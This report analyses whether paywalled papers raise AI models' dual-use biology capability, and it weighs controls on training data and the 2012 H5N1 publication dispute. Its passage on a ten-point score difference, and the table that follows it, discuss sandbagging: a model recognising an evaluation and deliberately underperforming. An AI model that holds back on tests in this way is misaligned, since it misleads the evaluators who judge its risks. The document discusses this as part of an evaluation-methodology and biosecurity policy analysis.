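People who consider tacit knowledge a major barrier to misuse can point to several of the trial's results. Very few novices finished the core tasks, even with help from models that had beaten experts on written tests. Participants who used models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may work better than text for teaching sterile technique and how to judge cell health by eye. Participants also did not have to acquire materials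 or set up a laboratory.

Other researchers argue that the trial measured the weaknesses of mid-2025 models. The reanalysis supports them, since more people with models failed because of a bad plan than because of poor results at the bench. Over half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, a skill biologists have traditionally taught in person. A novice who gets quick, accurate feedback may become good enough without an expert's skill. Many participants also made little use of what the models offered, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis.

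Hong and colleagues say that success at growing cells was much higher than anticipated, which would be strong evidence against the first view. But when planning the study, they had assumed a 53% success rate without models, close to the 55.3% they observed. The result is still evidence that novices can learn some hands-on skills from free material, but it is less surprising than it sounds.

The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if the advice were correct. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, correct advice would help more people reach the lab work, but most would still fail there. If bad advice is the main barrier, success should rise sharply with better models. The reanalysis partly supports both views. Fixing the advice would have removed the largest single group of failures, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still did not finish. Repeating the trial with current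 models would be much more informative than further analysis of the old data.

How much paywalled papers could matter also depends on whether the barrier is manual skill or wrong advice. A methods section can do little about a lack of manual skill. Paywalled papers could help with wrong advice, but only where the mistake comes from a missing fact that they supply. The best-documented mistakes in the trial were not of that kind.

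### Explaining a ten-point difference

Suppose one developer trains model A on a publisher's paywalled papers, and another trains model B without them. On a closed-book biology test, A scores 60% and B scores 50%. The ten-point difference has many possible explanations besides the papers.

Chance could account for much of the difference on a short test. With 107 questions, which is the number in VCT that need no image, the standard error of the difference would be about

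√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 107] ≈ 0.068,

if the errors of the two models were independent. Ten points would then be only about 1.5 standard errors. On 1,000 questions they would be about 4.5, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The calculation should use the scores on individual questions if the evaluator publishes them, because the models probably find many of the same questions hard.

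Refusals could produce the whole gap. If B refuses one question in six and gets 60% of the rest right, its score with refusals counted as wrong is

(5/6) × 60% = 50%.

The two models would then know equally much, as far as the test can tell.

A model may also score below its real ability because it recognises that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, while its results on one group of OpenAI's biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A small fall is weak evidence of this, but the possibility makes low scores harder to trust.

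| Other explanation for A's higher score | Published evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The number of questions, results for each question and the variation between repeated runs |
| A is larger or had better training of other kinds | A matched comparison in which only the papers differ |
| A simply trained on more scientific text | A matched comparison in which an equal amount of free scientific text replaces the papers |
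| B refused more questions | Refusal rates, with scores both before and after correction |
| A had search or supplied documents | The tools and documents available to each model |
| The questions or answers leaked into A's training data | A search of the corpus for the questions, and scores on new or unpublished material |
| A exploited clues in the wording | Scores on a version of the test with fewer shortcuts |
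| B recognised the test and held back | Results from different test settings, and evidence of evaluation awareness |
| A had better prompts or more attempts | The prompts, number of attempts and computing budget for each model |

Most published evaluations of finished models could include the evidence about chance, refusals, tools and prompts with little extra work. Explanations that involve training data are harder to rule out, because doing so requires either access to the corpus or training a second model for the purpose.

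If a developer trained two models, one with paywalled papers and one without, the kinds of questions on which the first model did better would be more informative than its total gain. Enzyme constants are a harmless example. If the model trained on paywalled papers gained ten points on constants that appear only in those papers and nothing on constants that free sources also give, the papers would have supplied specific facts. If it gained ten points on both, the papers may have repeated facts already in the corpus or made the model better at enzyme chemistry in general, and an equal amount of additional free text might have worked just as well.

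## Choosing among controls on training data

Developers, publishers and governments have to decide how to handle sensitive science in training data without knowing how much paywalled papers add to a model's dual-use capability. A developer can leave out every paywalled paper, or filter papers by subject, whether or not they are paywalled. A publisher can write safety conditions into the licences it sells to AI companies. Funders, governments and journals can put newly produced sensitive data or methods under managed access.

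| Control | What it blocks | What it misses | Cost to legitimate science | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out all paywalled papers | Facts and wordings that only those papers contain | Sensitive material in free sources, including the papers' own abstracts | High, because nearly all the excluded papers are harmless | The developer |
| Filtering by subject | Most documents on the chosen subjects, free or paywalled | Papers with unexpected vocabulary, and text supplied at run time | Moderate, because false alarms remove ordinary biology and medicine | The developer |
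| Safety conditions in licences | Uses that the contract forbids | Developers who never sign, and free or pirated copies | Probably low | The publisher and the developer |
| Managed access to new data or methods | Training and run-time use by anyone who has not passed the checks | Everything already public | Low overall, but heavy for a few fields | Funders, governments, journals and data repositories |

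### Leaving out every paywalled paper

This rule is easy to state, and a developer that buys no licences and screens out pirated copies already follows most of it. The trouble is that a paywall is a poor guide to hazard. Let h be the share of papers that are sensitive, r the share of sensitive papers that a rule removes, and f the share of harmless papers that it removes. The share of removed papers that are sensitive, called the rule's precision, is

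precision = r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h)).

If sensitive papers are as likely as any others to be paywalled, r equals f and the precision is h. The developer would do just as well by discarding the same number of papers at random.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 papers are sensitive and that half of the sensitive papers and half of the harmless ones are paywalled. Leaving out all paywalled papers would remove 50 sensitive papers and 49,950 harmless ones. A subject filter that catches 95% of sensitive papers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would remove 95 sensitive papers, nearly twice as many, and 1,998 harmless ones, one twenty-fifth as many.

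In practice, sensitive papers may be more or less likely than others to be paywalled, which would change these figures. Excluding paywalled papers would also remove a larger share of chemistry than of biology, since chemistry is less open. Counting papers overstates both the safety benefit and the loss of useful knowledge, because free sources restate much of what the excluded papers report.

### Sensitive material in free preprints

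A study of preprints gives some idea of what would stay in the corpus. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a free preprint server for biology. They looked only at titles and abstracts. A search for terms from US and international control lists found 2,361 papers (4.5%), and the researchers examined the 1,000 most recent of these more closely.

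GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine came from US definitions of dual-use research of concern and three from definitions of research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers devised the other five to capture sensitive technical detail. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

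They flagged 232 papers. That is 23.2% of the 1,000 scored papers, not of the 52,713. If the other papers that passed the keyword search had the same rate, the total would be about

0.232 × 2,361 ≈ 548,

or 1% of the whole collection. This is only a rough estimate, because the scored papers were the newest and the keyword search must have missed papers that use other words.

To check for false alarms, the researchers scored 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected and 500 random arXiv papers. These averaged 0.020 and 0.001 across all the criteria, compared with 1.162 for the papers that passed the search, so the method rarely flags unrelated research as sensitive. This is an easier test than separating a worrying paper about a dangerous virus from a routine paper about the same virus. The harder test would require comparing the model's judgements with experts', and the researchers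 acknowledge that they had no large-scale human validation.

They also measured how well the three runs agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1. By convention, 0.80 is enough for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and eight reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding. The weakest was 0.33. Several criteria also have different names in the reliability results than in the paper's definitions, which makes it hard to tell which ones the model scored consistently.

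The choice of model mattered even more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the same 1,000 papers an average of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average. Another model could therefore flag a very different share, so 23.2% is better read as the output of one screening method than as the proportion of these papers that are dangerous. Sharma and colleagues say that a flag indicates neither imminent harm nor negligence by a paper's authors.

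Still, a developer that left out every paywalled paper would keep all 232 of these preprints. It could also keep their abstracts if journals later published the final versions behind a paywall.

### Filtering by subject

A subject filter would cover those preprints, and Sharma and colleagues suggest using their pipeline to choose what to remove from training corpora. Because the two models' scores differed so much, a developer would first have to decide which model and threshold to use.

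Developers have mostly made such decisions alone. The team behind Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, announced in February 2025 that it had excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms (Euronews, 2026). Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that developers were making a "best guess" because they had no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*).

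Filtering also limits what legitimate users can do with a model. Evo 2 is poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, so it is less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to people with bad intentions. Text filters have the same drawback when they remove ordinary medical writing.

One developer's filter also does not restrict what others do. As Pannu points out, third parties can further train a filtered open model on data that are still on the web. A filter protects best when the model's weights stay private or the removed material is hard to get.

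### Safety conditions in publishers' licences

A publisher that sells its catalogue to an AI company could attach conditions to the sale. It might require the company to filter out papers on listed subjects, or to test the trained model for dual-use capability before release. It might also license sensitive papers only for use in a search product that checks users' identities. These conditions could leave most of the catalogue available for training.

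Biomedical databases already use contracts to control how their data is used. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes data access agreements that restrict researchers to public-interest projects and forbid malicious or unduly dangerous aims. It suggests that a secure data facility could also specify which safety evaluations a developer must run before taking a trained model out, and which safeguards the released model must have. A publisher could borrow these terms, but they would be much harder to enforce once a developer had its own copy of the papers.

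The biggest weakness of contracts is that they bind only the companies that sign them. A developer could instead use pirated copies, as publishers accuse Meta of doing, train on free restatements, or buy from a publisher with weaker terms. If courts decide that training on copyrighted work is lawful without a licence, publishers will have less bargaining power. They also have little control over articles under open licences, which anyone may copy.

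Enforcement would also be difficult. A publisher can't inspect a model's weights to see whether the developer removed a set of papers before training, so it would need access to the developer's records or an independent auditor. Most publishers also lack the expertise to decide which papers are sensitive. They would need a list or criteria from biosecurity experts, and a detailed list would itself be a hazard if it leaked.

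Conditions are easier to enforce when a publisher supplies papers at run time, because the publisher can check the user, log requests and cut off access. Safety conditions may therefore work best for papers that a publisher supplies in this way and withholds from training.

### The dispute over two H5N1 papers

Publishing a study's conclusions while restricting its methods would keep the methods from both models and most readers. The best-known attempt involved two papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo submitted the other to *Nature*. NIH funded both projects.

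In autumn 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of experts, to review the manuscripts. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials, a restriction the board had never recommended before.

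The members explained their reasoning in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged that the potential harm from full publication exceeded the benefits, and that the basic result alone would be enough to warn the world. The government passed this nonbinding advice to the authors and journals.

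The plan required a system for giving the full details to people who needed them, and none existed. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals' editors would consider removing details only if flu researchers and health officials could still get them. The journals' paywalls would have been no substitute, since any subscriber could have read the methods.

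In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 participants to discuss the papers. They agreed that redaction was not a viable option, given the urgent public health needs. Some pointed out that no practical mechanism existed to limit access, and that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed. According to the meeting report, it was also doubtful that the details would stay confidential if they were distributed to so many groups in different countries.

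NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts. NIH director Francis Collins told the members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Withholding data could also have endangered a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and none. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision.

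In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority said that the revised papers did not appear to enable near-term misuse, that the data might help health officials monitor the virus, and that pandemic preparedness depended on countries sharing information freely. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could enable near-term misuse and that monitoring programmes were not equipped to benefit from it soon. Both groups wanted a mechanism for controlled access to sensitive findings.

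It is hard to know how much of the reversal came from a lower estimate of the risk and how much from the lack of a workable alternative. Board member Michael Imperiale called the impossibility of selective sharing a major factor, according to CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*. After the vote, acting chair Paul Keim and several colleagues still said they would have preferred controlled access. The case is therefore strong evidence that withholding methods fails unless an access system already exists, but only weak evidence that withholding them is wrong in principle.

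### What the critics said

The original recommendation angered many flu researchers. The virologist Peter Palese (2012), in *Don't censor life-saving science*, called it unacceptable to control who could see such information. Virology Blog's *H5N1 facts not fear* (2012) reports the view that NSABB's choice of papers looked arbitrary, given what journals had already published about influenza. *The Fight over Flu*, a comment in *Nature*, assumed that more redacted papers would follow, and asked who would control access to the details and who would stop recipients from sharing them.

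Michael Osterholm, a board member, criticised the reversal. He complained that the organisers of the March meeting had filled it with flu researchers who had an interest in the outcome. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, quotes Osterholm's letter, which said that ruling out redaction had merely "kicked the can down the road". NIH denied the bias and said that some of Osterholm's claims rested on misunderstandings, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

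Redaction also brought the papers under US and Dutch export controls, because the shortened versions the authors agreed to submit no longer counted as full sharing of the data. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) describes how the Dutch government kept its restrictions after the board's reversal and Fouchier's team had to obtain an export licence to publish. A journal that restricts methods today could face similar rules when it shares them with approved researchers abroad.

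Sharma and colleagues nonetheless propose a version of the same idea, in which journals could keep abstracts open and give detailed methods only to authenticated researchers, much as some genomic databases already do. Journals now have better tools for checking users than they had in 2012. But the researchers found their sensitive indicators in titles and abstracts, which this proposal would leave open. They expect methods sections to contain more of the critical detail, which is plausible, but they have not yet screened any.

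Their other suggestions are milder, and none requires new legislation. Authors could tick a box to declare sensitive content when they post a preprint, grant applicants could submit a short self-assessment, and university safety committees could use automated scores to decide which projects experts should review first. However, self-declaration depends on authors recognising the risk in their own work.

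### Biosecurity Data Levels

The H5N1 dispute began after the researchers had finished their experiments, but Bloomfield and colleagues propose a system that would start before scientists collect any data. It would sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much they could contribute to dangerous capabilities in a model trained on them. Despite the similar name, BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

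| Level | Data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Data that could teach a model general patterns in viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users, with hardware security keys |
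| BDL-3 | Data on worrying traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, inside a secure facility |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with more dangerous traits than known natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Users screened in advance, with the closest monitoring |

The higher levels focus on functional data, which link a virus's genetic makeup to what it does. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that living systems are too complex for a model to predict such effects reliably from genetic sequences alone, though they acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness this way. If models can generalise well enough from sequences, the levels will need revision, because the strictest controls would be on the wrong data.

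At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse English health records without taking copies, already works this way. For the most hazardous data, the facility could also forbid researchers to remove the weights of models they train. Such facilities have not yet handled very large training runs and would need much more computing power to do so.

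The proposal would apply only to new data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, argues that removing existing information from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health work that relies on it. Most of the data that future biological models will need do not exist yet, so controls on new data could still have a large effect.

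This argument is more convincing for specialised biological models than for general language models, which can learn from decades of published articles that the levels would not restrict. The levels also cover only pathogen data, not chemistry or the prose of scientific papers. They matter to paywalls mainly because a journal could publish an article openly while a secure facility held the sensitive measurements that would otherwise go into the article's supplementary files. Those measurements would then be unavailable even to subscribers.

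Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the system in the United States. Scientists would classify their planned data before starting work, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover privately funded laboratories, unlike earlier US policies that bound only those with government grants. Laboratories in other countries would have to follow similar rules, or the same data could appear online elsewhere.

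### Open-science objections and replies

The most serious objection is that controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020, and that vaccine makers were using early data before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research on how the virus behaved might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

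Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate this problem and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The blog post replies that a panel would have had to make that decision in January 2020, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Even a short delay could have slowed work on vaccines and tests. An exception that took effect automatically when health authorities reported an unexplained cluster of cases would be faster, but it would open the data when their potential for misuse was hardest to judge.

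Scientists also have career reasons to share openly. An earlier post by the same author, *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), points out that promotion committees have only recently begun to value open-source code and models, and that most would give little credit for a tool with restricted access. Running a controlled service also costs money for years after a grant ends. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress fund a shared platform, with user fees paying for its upkeep. This could cover the running costs but would not change how committees judge restricted tools.

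Researchers have reason to expect delays, because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request. Scientists have also complained that some of these committees' decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite these complaints as the reason for the deadlines and appeals they propose, but it is unclear whether a new board would meet its deadlines.

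Some researchers doubt that the danger justifies any of these controls. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports that the largest barrier to misusing protein design tools is turning a digital design into a working physical protein. Many researchers also think the tools help defence more than attack, because they can speed up development of antitoxins and other countermeasures.

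Pannu replies that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and that nobody can recall high-risk data from the open web. A board can lift a restriction on new data later, but it cannot undo publication. This is a good argument for caution with a small amount of exceptionally sensitive data. It does not justify broad restrictions, because delaying useful research can also do permanent harm, as the COVID-19 example suggests.

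### Adoption by late 2026

Subject filtering has the clearest record of use. Evo 2's developers used it, the developers of the protein model ESM3 excluded viral proteins from its training data, and OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data of its gpt-oss models. Each developer did so voluntarily and used its own criteria.

Some open corpora, such as the Common Pile, leave out paywalled papers, but because of copyright and not for safety.

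Safety conditions in licences are much harder to trace. Ithaka S+R has found no standard terms, and outsiders rarely see the contracts, so a publisher could have added such a condition without the public knowing.

Managed access has long been used in medical privacy and is spreading to biosecurity. Yassif mentions work on it at CEPI, an organisation that uses AI to speed up vaccine development. In January 2026 NTI published a framework for biological AI tools, with four levels of risk and stricter checks on users at each higher level. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data since a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California, but they endorsed the general idea, not the five levels in particular.

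Government oversight has concentrated on experiments. On 29 March 2012, the first day of NSABB's second review of the H5N1 papers, the US government released a policy requiring federal agencies to identify and monitor the dual-use research they fund. The policy did not create the access system NSABB had asked for. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, described federal biological data as "fragmented, siloed, and ungoverned" and called for a single tiered framework to replace agencies' incompatible data-use agreements.
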